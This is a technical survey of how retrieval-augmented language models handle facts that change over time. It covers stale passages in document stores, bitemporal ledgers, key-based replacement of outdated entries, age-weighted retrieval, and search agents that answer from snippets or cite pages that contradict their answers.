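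In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) stored each version of a French tax law article with the dates on which it applied, and software selected the version in force on the question's date. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 98.3% on 209 questions, compared with 2.7% when they saw only the current text. The second figure is low partly because the researchers chose questions that the current text does not answer. Still, the results show that models of many sizes can use the right version once software has selected it.

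Field names also need to be specific. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots with web search confused the date of an event with the date of the article, and a field called just "date" could cause the same confusion. The chatbots also made errors when converting units. One converted 2,500 miles to 4,096 km instead of about 4,023 km. Storing the unit with the value lets ordinary software do the conversion.

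Names are harder to match than dates. "Adams Township, Ohio" fits both townships, so the record needs the county or an identifier. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on five pairs of historical people with identical names. From the names alone, every model got every pair wrong. Given source details such as dates and family ties, no model mistook two people for one, though one model abstained on one pair. In law, the scope can also include the people a rule covers. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a legal system must record when a ruling changed the law and for whom.

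Storing a single date with a fact may still not be enough. The Nebraska records give the wage on 1 January 1997 and on 1 January 1998, but not the day it rose. The store needs a start and an end date for each wage to answer a question about June 1997.

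## Old and new versions of a fact in the same store

Most document collections do not record when each fact became true or when it stopped being true. When a fact changes, somebody adds a new page, but the old one often stays, and a search can return either or both. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm the old version does.

### Finding changed facts in Wikipedia

They needed many facts that had really changed, so they compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024:

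1. Software lists the sentences that differ between two copies of an article. This produced 3.7 million pairs of sentences.
2. Simple rules discard about three-quarters of the pairs, such as those that differ only by a spelling correction.
3. A small language model, trained on pairs that people had labelled, discards 86% of the rest because the facts are the same.
4. Llama 3.1 70B writes a question to which the two sentences give different answers, then reviews its own work.

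For example, the June copy names Lord de Mauley as Master of the Horse, an office in the British royal household, and the July copy names Lord Ashton of Hyde. The question is who holds the office now.

The result was 96,124 questions and a searchable collection of 219,463 documents, including the old versions of the articles. When people checked 500 of the questions and answers, at least 98.4% passed on each quality criterion.

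A right answer scores +1, a reply that the model is unsure scores 0, and a wrong answer, which Ouyang and colleagues call harmful, scores −1. A model that always guesses and is right half the time therefore scores the same as one that always abstains.

### What an old passage does to the answer

The main tests used 10,000 of the questions and three open models from 2024. Each context below has three passages, except in the last row. The first three columns of figures are for Llama 3.1 70B, and the scores are on a scale from −100 to 100.

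| Passages in the context | Right | Missing | Harmful | Score, Llama 70B | Score, Llama 8B | Score, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, two merely related | 93.0% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 88.7 | 84.5 | 73.1 |
| Current, old, one merely related | 81.1% | 4.7% | 14.1% | 67.0 | 48.2 | 34.6 |
| Old, two merely related | 14.0% | 5.0% | 81.0% | −67.1 | −64.9 | −60.7 |
| None | 9.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% | −19.2 | −11.0 | −1.5 |

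An old passage on its own is much worse than no passage. Without a passage, the models mostly expressed uncertainty, but with the old one they confidently gave the old answer. Adding the current passage removed most of these errors, though many more remained than without the old passage.

The models had enough information to choose the current passage, because the prompt gave today's date and each document's last-modified date and told them to give an up-to-date answer. GPT-4o did no better on a sample of 1,000 questions, where its score fell from 88.4 with only the current passage to 63.3 with both the current and outdated passages.

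Sorting the passages by date doesn't work for every model either. Given only the current and the old passage, Llama 70B scored 83.9 when the newer one came first and 61.0 when it came last. Qwen and GPT-4o did better when the newer passage came last, with Qwen rising from 7.8 to 61.5 and GPT-4o from 58.0 to 71.4.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to keep old documents out of the context by having the search engine favour recent ones. This reduced the share of questions with an old version in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with the current version there from 87% to 70%, probably because a current fact need not be a recent one. For example, the page naming Lord Ashton was four months old by November and still correct.

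The old documents in this test are earlier versions of the same articles, so they resemble the current ones more closely than most outdated web pages would. The models are also two years old.

A smaller experiment shows the effect of the old version more directly. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two open models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. When three of the statements were unrelated to the question, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the old version of the fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B, and in every error the model gave the old answer.

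In that test, however, the "new" facts are invented and the old ones are often true. One question asks who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later statement changes the answer from Pierre Beaumarchais to Thomas Kyd. Parametric knowledge probably made the old answer more likely.

### Why similarity cannot tell a replacement from a repetition

The obvious remedy is to remove the old version when the new one arrives. Suppose a store contains "The service runs on port 8000" and somebody adds "The service runs on port 8080". (A port is a number that other programs use to connect to the service.) The second sentence replaces the first. A new sentence such as "Port 8000 is where the service listens" would only repeat the first, so the software could ignore it.

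An embedding is a poor guide to which of these has happened. The replacement changes one number and leaves every other word in place, while the repetition changes most of the words. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured the cosine similarity of 98 pairs of statements:

| Second statement | Pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Adds detail to the first | 22 | 0.938 |
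| Contradicts the first | 22 | 0.812 |
| Repeats the first | 32 | 0.800 |
| Is about something else | 22 | 0.477 |

With so few pairs, the gap between 0.812 and 0.800 is too small to show that contradictions are generally closer than repetitions. But no cut-off separates the two. Even among the 15 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.98, only 10 were repetitions. A system that discarded every new statement this similar to an old one would sometimes discard an update.

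### Two dates for every fact

Database designers worked out a better method in the 1980s. For each fact, they record the period when it was true in the world (valid time) and the period when it was the accepted record in the database (transaction time). *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) applies this method to an AI agent's memory. Whoever adds a fact supplies the valid time, the database records the transaction time, and an update marks the old entry as ended without erasing it.

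Here is a ledger for the service's port. A dash means the period is still open, and each period includes its first day but not its last.

| Entry | Port | True from | True until | Entered | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8000 | 1 January | – | 1 January | 10 March |
| 2 | 8000 | 1 January | 10 March | 10 March | 20 March |
| 3 | 8080 | 10 March | – | 10 March | 20 March |
| 4 | 8000 | 1 January | 3 March | 20 March | – |
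| 5 | 8080 | 3 March | – | 20 March | – |

On 10 March somebody reports that the service has moved to port 8080. The software withdraws entry 1, which listed port 8000 with no end date, and adds entries 2 and 3. On 20 March an engineer finds in the logs that the move took place on 3 March. To correct the record, the software withdraws entries 2 and 3 and adds entries 4 and 5.

The ledger can now answer three different questions:

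- Which port does the service use today? Of the entries nobody has withdrawn, entry 5 covers today, so the answer is 8080.
- Which port did it use on 5 March? Entry 5 covers that date too, so the answer is again 8080.
- On 12 March, which port did the records give for 5 March? Entries 2 and 3 were in force then, and entry 2 covers 5 March, so the answer is 8000.

The third answer correctly describes the records, though it is wrong about the service. It would explain why someone investigating a failed connection on 12 March looked at the wrong port.

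Language models can confuse the date of a page version with the date it was collected when they have to tell the two apart themselves. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its version date and the date on which a program had collected it. In one example, the August 2024 version lists an ice hockey player with the Columbus Blue Jackets, the July 2025 version lists the player with the Boston Bruins, and the question asks for the player's team on 16 July 2025. The collection date has no bearing on the answer, since fetching an old version again does not update its contents.

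The researchers labeled one version as collected on the question's date and the other as collected the next day, then swapped the labels. Five open-weight models were 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less accurate when the older version had the question's date than when the newer one did. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. Telling the models not to choose by collection date hardly helped. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on a set of 128 pages, so the strongest models seem to handle this confusion well.

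For weaker models, software can choose which version of a fact the model sees. When Oh and colleagues passed on only the latest version available on the date asked about, accuracy on questions about the earlier of two dates rose by 15.0 to 30.9 points. They warn that this rule can discard later corrections. In the port ledger, applying it to the question about 5 March would give 8000, the figure on record that day.

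### Closing the old entry automatically

Somebody or something has to notice that a new statement replaces an old one. Yadav's system, MemStrata, does this with a key made of the subject and the relation:

1. A language model turns each new statement into a triple, such as (the service's port, is, 8080), or reports that it contains no single changeable value.
2. Software looks for an open entry with the same subject and relation.
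3. If there is none, it stores the new fact. If there is one with the same object, the statement is a repetition.
4. If the object differs, the software closes the old entry and opens a new one.
5. When a question arrives, the search covers only open entries.

The comparison in steps 2 to 4 uses neither similarity nor a language model's judgement. Yadav tested it on four sets of changes to software, each with 20 or 30 cases. In every case the old and new sentences were identical except for one value, and the system received the old one first. The last two columns come from a second run, in which the model had to answer:

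| Kind of change | Right, ordinary RAG | Right, MemStrata | Old value given, RAG | Old value given, MemStrata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions and similar (30) | 43% | 100% | 40% | 3% |
| Settings (20) | 25% | 100% | 35% | 0% |
| Version numbers (20) | 20% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Interfaces between programs (20) | 40% | 95% | 35% | 0% |

Much of RAG's low accuracy in the first run came from the model declining to answer. When the model had to answer, RAG was right 63–85% of the time. The comparison also favours MemStrata because the sentences had no dates. Only their order of arrival showed which was current, and ordinary RAG did not pass that order to the model. A fairer baseline would have shown the model both sentences with their dates.

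The test shows that the replacement rule causes the improvement. Switching the rule off, with the rest of the system largely unchanged, lowered average accuracy from 99% to 33%.

Yadav develops MemStrata. All the answers came from one model with 7 billion weights. The templated sentences suit the first step, extraction, which found a usable key in about 97% of the function cases but only about 44% of the cases in a set written in freer prose. On that set, MemStrata scored 62%, compared with 74% for RAG with a language model reranking the results. Yadav left the set out of the main results because it mostly measures extraction, but ordinary documents are closer to free prose than to templates. The ledger keeps closed entries, but Yadav did not test questions about past dates.

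Extraction can cause the software to leave an outdated entry open or close one that is still true. The first happens if the model calls the subject "the service's port" in one triple and "the port the API listens on" in the next, because the keys differ. The second happens if the service listens on two ports, because the keys match.

When facts are hard to extract, a system can track versions of whole documents instead, as in the French tax law study. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a system of this kind, VersionRAG, that correctly answered 90% of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for plain RAG.

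### When the latest statement should not win

MemStrata treats whatever arrives last as current. If somebody uploaded a manual on 25 March that was written in January and gives the port as 8000, MemStrata would close the entry for 8080 and restore the old port. To prevent this, the software has to compare the dates on which the facts became true, which requires the manual to have a date.

A later statement may also be false, or true only in some circumstances. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between real updates, later contradictions that should not overwrite a stable fact, and statements that are true under different conditions. For instance, the service might use port 8000 for testing and 8080 for customers. In that case the key needs another part, just as the minimum wage needed a state and a date.

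*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a cautious rule that settles fewer conflicts than "the last statement wins" and leaves the rest open. The rule lowered the rate of wrong overwrites by 67.8% on a question-answering test and 45.3% on a synthetic test of shared memory. Somebody then has to settle the open conflicts, or the system has to show the user both values.

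### Tests of dated knowledge graphs

Zep, whose open-source engine is called Graphiti, is the best-known product that stores facts this way. It builds a knowledge graph from conversations and records when each fact became true and when it stopped being true. In principle, it can retrieve where a user lived in February even after the user has moved, as *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) explains. Zep's own evaluation does not score whether new facts replace old ones, according to *ATANT v1.1* (2026).

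The most independent test is unfavourable. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, whose questions on replaced facts use long numbered lists like the one with Thomas Kyd. All three systems below used GPT-4o mini:

| System | One fact needed | Several facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | 7% | 3% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 48% | 3% |
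| Whole list in the context, up to the model's limit | 45% | 5% |

Zep received the list in pieces eight times as long as those used for keyword search, which may have made extraction harder. The list also marks newer facts with serial numbers, not dates. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) cautions that low scores on this benchmark may reflect its questions and scoring rather than an inability to forget.

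The list does suit a simple replacement rule. *TEPA* (2026) reports that, on the list's shortest version, keeping only the latest value for each key scored 89.0% on single-fact questions, compared with 58.3% for keeping everything. The advantage may not extend to questions that require a chain of facts. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), storing facts by key was at first worse than a flat list on such questions.

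Two developers of rival systems have also tested Graphiti. *MoM* (2026) gave it two conflicting reports of an object's location, with no clue to which was right, and later a check that showed the correct location. Graphiti kept both reports valid in only 10.7% of 140 cases, and after the check it gave the right location 39.3% of the time. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), it passed 39% of 44 questions about facts with several versions and gave a stale answer to 43%. Neither group had a reason to tune Graphiti well, but their results are consistent with the benchmark's.

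Simply showing the dates to the answering model may bring much of the benefit. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) compared four methods on 78 questions about updated facts, using a small, old model. Search without dates got 41.0% right, and search with dates got 55.1%. Using only the most recent statements got 60.3%, and the paper's own graph of versions got 52.6%. *post-graph-rag* (2026) found that its dated graph did 16.3 points better on such questions when it passed the dates to the answering model.

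### Weighting facts by age

Some systems avoid deciding which fact replaces which and trust every fact less as it gets older. In Syed, Silaghi and colleagues' *Chronofy* (2026), the weight of a fact is

$$w = q\,e^{-\beta t}$$

where $q$ is the reliability of the source, $t$ is the fact's age and $\beta$ is the rate of decay. Suppose a hospital has two potassium readings for a patient, one from yesterday and one from six months ago. With a perfectly reliable source and a $\beta$ of 0.1 per day, yesterday's reading keeps 90% of its weight and the older one keeps almost nothing, which is sensible. But a blood type recorded six months ago would also lose almost all its weight, although it is as good as new.

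The rate therefore has to differ by kind of fact. Syed and colleagues got the best retrieval on the records of 100 patients with a rate of 0 for diagnoses, 0.001 for prescriptions and vital signs, and 0.05 for laboratory results. The low rate for vital signs is odd, since a pulse changes faster than most blood values, so these rates may depend as much on the retrieval test as on how quickly each kind of fact changes.

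Favouring recent facts can also reduce accuracy. On 897 questions about news, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 45.0% right with ordinary similarity search and 38.1% when the search favoured the newest articles. Many of the questions were about a particular time in the past. Favouring articles close to that time raised accuracy to 48.8% when the researchers supplied the right date, but only to 45.9% when software had to find the date in the question.

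Chronofy also uses the weights to judge whether an answer is safe to rely on, giving each answer the weight of the most decayed fact behind it. On the same questions, this score ranked a right answer above a wrong one 47.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 55.6% for the model's own confidence. Chronofy flags answers whose score falls below a limit, and it flagged 29.4% of all answers but only 24.6% of the confidently wrong ones. Syed and colleagues point out that every passage in this test was relevant to its question, which limited how well the score could separate right answers from wrong ones.

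A stored value's age is a reasonable guide to whether it is still correct if it measures something that drifts without anyone announcing the change, such as potassium or a refrigerator's temperature. A stored port number may be correct for ten years and then wrong a minute after somebody changes the port, so the system needs a record of the change.

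## Web search that finds the current fact and still gives the old one

When a fact changes, outdated pages remain on the open web, so a model that searches there has to work out which page is current. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of the pages and confirmed that he was, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

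A search result usually consists of a title, an address and a short extract from the page, called a snippet. The model needs another tool call to read the rest of the page. Luna had limited its search to PayPal's own site and put Chriss's name in the query, which favoured pages about Chriss. It cited an outdated article from that site, so a reader who followed the link would probably have found the same wrong answer.

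### Facts too new for the models to know

Walters and colleagues wanted facts that the models could not have learned in training. The latest training cutoff any developer had reported was 16 February 2026, so the researchers kept only changes that took effect after that date and that nobody had announced before 1 February. Their 225 facts include 62 revisions to US drug labels, 52 financial facts such as quarterly revenue, 47 athletes' transfers between clubs and 43 deaths. The rest are changes of company officers and reclassified chemicals. Each fact has an old and a current value, so a grader can tell a stale answer from other mistakes.

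Luna first answered with its own web search, as a customer would use it. Because live results vary, the researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models the same ten saved results for each fact. A model could open the pages, but every query returned the same list. The list always included the page with the current fact, so stale answers in these runs can't be explained by the search missing that page.

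Every prompt gave the date. Some asked an open question, such as which club Bernardo Silva plays for. Others asked the model to check a claim or to find the one outdated line in a list of otherwise true statements.

Without search, the models judged 46–58% of the claims correctly, which is close to guessing. Saved search results raised each model's accuracy by 27–42 percentage points. The table shows accuracy on open questions, excluding abstentions, and two measures that cover all prompt types. A citation counts as unfaithful if the cited page contradicts the answer.

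| Model | Open questions right | Opened no page | Answers with an unfaithful citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own search | 93.5% | 53.6% | 2.6% |
| Luna | 91.8% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.8% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

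Luna skipped the pages far more often with its own search than with the saved results, yet it judged more claims correctly (97.5% against 89.6%). This shows that a model can answer most such questions from snippets. The two searches returned different material, so reading less may still have hurt its accuracy.

### Do snippets cause the stale answers?

With the saved results, answers based on snippets alone were stale about five times as often as answers that cited an opened page:

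| What the model did | Stale answers | Unfaithful citations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Cited a page it had opened | 1.3% | 2.3% |

This is only an association. The figures pool all seven configurations, and Qwen3 8B, the least accurate, also skipped pages most often, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models rather than from skipping pages.

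The kind of fact also matters. When the open-weight models answered sports questions from snippets alone, 20.2% of their answers were stale, compared with 2.1% when they cited a page they had opened. This may be because some searches returned both the old club and the new one. Of the 47 transfers, 34 had at least one saved snippet naming the new club and 33 had at least one naming the old club, so at least 20 had both. The drug-label snippets never gave the old wording, but they gave the new wording for only 5 of 62 facts, so a model usually had to open the page to find anything useful.

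For a more direct test, Walters and colleagues took 50 claims that a footballer or basketball player still belonged to a former club. They compared three conditions and counted how often each model wrongly endorsed the claim:

| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
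| Qwen3 8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma opened no page in any of its 14 failures, and putting the player's current Wikipedia page in the prompt fixed all 14. This is good evidence that Gemma can use the page once it has it. But this change also removed the other nine search results, the need to choose among the results, and the extra steps of a search, so the test does not isolate the effect of opening a page. Qwen still endorsed 8 of the claims with the right page in its prompt.

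Qwen endorsed only one of the 50 old claims with no evidence, but 16 after searching. The low first figure does not necessarily mean that Qwen knew the new clubs, because it may have rejected claims or declined to judge them without knowing. Still, its searches returned material that made the old claims look right.

In a search, the question comes before the pages, so it may be thousands of words back by the time the model answers. Another experiment therefore repeated the whole prompt after each opened page, which fixed 41 of 157 failed checks of fact sheets. The researchers re-ran only failures, so chance may account for a few of these fixes. For Gemma without reasoning, repeating the prompt fixed 1 of 22.

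Other search agents also leave useful pages unopened. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), ten Qwen3.5 runs adopted a wrong answer that the prompt had hinted at. Eight of them had the right page among their search results, but only three opened it. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that snippets filled 66–85% of the context in long searches, while the pages that agents opened filled only 2–16%.

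### Citations that contradict the answer, or did not produce it

When open questions in Walters and colleagues' study asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. A reader who opens the link will usually discover the mistake, but not in a case like PayPal's, where the cited page is also out of date.

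A citation can also support an answer without being its source, because the model may answer from memory and then attach a passage that happens to match. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests for this by changing a value in the retrieved passages, usually a date, and asking the question again. If the answer still gives the original value, the model took it from memory rather than from the passages.

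By this test, six small models answered from memory 1.2–15.7% of the time. The four larger ones cited a source for 89–100% of these answers, about as often as for answers taken from the passages. How often a model answers from memory depends on the size of the change. Qwen2.5 7B kept its own date 4.6% of the time when the new date differed by 2–5 years and 16.3% when it differed by 120–200 years, probably because an absurd date is easier to reject.

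Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying answers the model gave from memory. In ordinary use, it can hardly distinguish them from answers based on the passage, because any answer that agrees with the passage passes the check, whether or not the model used the passage.

Rewarding right answers does not seem to fix this. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful in this causal sense on Wikipedia-based questions. Three search agents trained to answer correctly did no better than the model they started from, and one did slightly worse.

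Larger models have this problem too. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared 761,495 citations from ten commercial search models with the cited pages and judged that 30.6% distorted their source. The rate was 12.3% for Claude Haiku and 42.3% for GPT-5. These figures are much higher than Walters and colleagues' partly because Seo and colleagues also counted claims that the page did not contain. GPT-5 did, however, choose more suitable sources than Claude Haiku.

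### What happens inside the network

Some models gave the old club even when the new one was in their context. To see how this happened, Walters and colleagues examined the models' internal calculations. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. The model converts the last layer's numbers into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that conversion to the earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of which answer the model favours at each stage.

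The researchers gave three models two versions of a prompt. Both stated the old club as a fact and ended just before the club's name, as in "Anthony Gordon plays for". Only one version included the player's current Wikipedia page. For each club $c$, they measured how much the page changed its score $s$:

$$\Delta_c = s(c \mid \text{page}) - s(c \mid \text{no page})$$

In the late layers of Qwen3 8B, the web page raised the score for Barcelona, Gordon's new club, by 15.59 and lowered the score for Newcastle United, his old club, by 5.96. Qwen answered "Barcelona", but gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle on the same prompt.

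These are the average changes over the upper third of the layers. The scales differ, so the figures are comparable only within a model.

| Model (successes, failures) | New club, success | New club, failure | Old club, success | Old club, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (62, 9) | +19.03 | +5.67 | −21.19 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b (23, 34) | +2.34 | +0.92 | −2.39 | −0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B (40, 13) | +9.46 | +3.42 | −7.39 | −2.41 |

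Even in failures, the page increased support for the new club, but the old club's score fell much less than in successes. When Qwen and gpt-oss failed, the new club typically ranked ahead in some of the upper layers before the old one overtook it near the end. When Gemma failed, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

Walters and colleagues conclude that the network promotes the retrieved answer but does not suppress the old one enough. That fits Gemma well. In the other two models, the new club's gain shrank to a little over a third of its usual size and the old club's loss shrank about as much, so weak support for the new answer may matter just as much. Results from a second method, the Jacobian lens, support the researchers' conclusion more clearly. In these two models, it showed the old club's loss shrinking to about a fifth of its usual size and the new club's gain only to about half.

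The readings show what accompanies a wrong answer but not yet what causes it, since something earlier in the network could produce both the scores and the answer. The method is also imprecise because it tracks the first token of a word in the club's name, and in a third to a half of replies the model began with some other token, such as a formatting mark. Gemma's pattern is based on nine failures. The prompts also stated the old club as a fact, which an ordinary search question does not do.

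To test for a causal link, researchers have to change a model's internal numbers and check whether its answer changes. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on questions about who holds an office, using four small models that had learned both the old and the new holder. Adding a date to the question often led the models to give the new name. The researchers then copied the numbers at one layer from the run with the date into the run without it, which flipped the answer in 72–85% of cases at the best layer. The models retrieved nothing, so the result does not confirm the account of the football transfers. In a comparable test for the transfers, researchers would weaken the old club's signal in the upper layers and check whether the model then named the new club.

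### Tests of larger models

Walters and colleagues tested only one commercial model, Luna, which they chose for its low cost, so stronger models may do better. Most prompts required a fixed answer line. In a separate check without search, that requirement lowered Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 points compared with free prose, so everyday answers may be worse than these results suggest.

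*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; current results from August 2026) tested four models, each with its own web search, on 288 questions whose answers had changed since training. GPT-5 answered 71.4% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.2%. When a search did not lead to a correct answer, the usual cause was a poor query or a poor source. The rarest cause was failing to use good evidence, which accounted for 7–16% of the errors examined.

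The news study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, supports the same conclusion. Failure to find the right source caused 71.5% of the chatbots' errors, while overriding the retrieved evidence caused 8.2% and confusion about dates caused 1.8%. The saved lists used by Walters and colleagues always included the right page, so the remaining errors were mainly in using it, which is compatible with these results.

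On harder questions, large models use less of the evidence they find. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that in long searches, large open-weight models used evidence for the answer within three rounds of finding it less than a third of the time. More than half of their queries came from their own guesses rather than from anything they had found, much as Luna's query started from Chriss's name. On new questions about obscure events of the previous 90 days, 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 28–43%, compared with 51–77% on an older test that people find about equally hard.

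*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions whose answers change daily or weekly, such as which exhibitions open this month. The best of eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged about 46%. Relying on snippets without opening the page accounted for 20% of the failures, and mistakes about time for another 20%. One question required a model to identify a city from an institute founded there in October 2025 and then find the current month's exhibitions. The model searched for exhibitions in October 2025, although its instructions gave the date as January 2026.

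A model seems better able to choose between old and new text when it already knows about the change. Phan and Nguyen (2026) gave models passages from before and after Vietnam redrew its provinces in 2025 (*ViAdminShift*). Small models that had not learned of the reform in training gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, compared with 0–5% for five models that had, though those five also differed from the small models in size or maker.

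Kale also improved accuracy without having the models open any pages. Ordinary software sent each question to Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results, using only their titles and snippets. Accuracy rose to 90.9% for GPT-5 and 88.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The whole search system differed, so the gain can't be attributed to any single change, but it suggests that snippets are often enough when the search is good. For the PayPal question, a query for the company's chief executive that left out Chriss's name might have brought up Lores.
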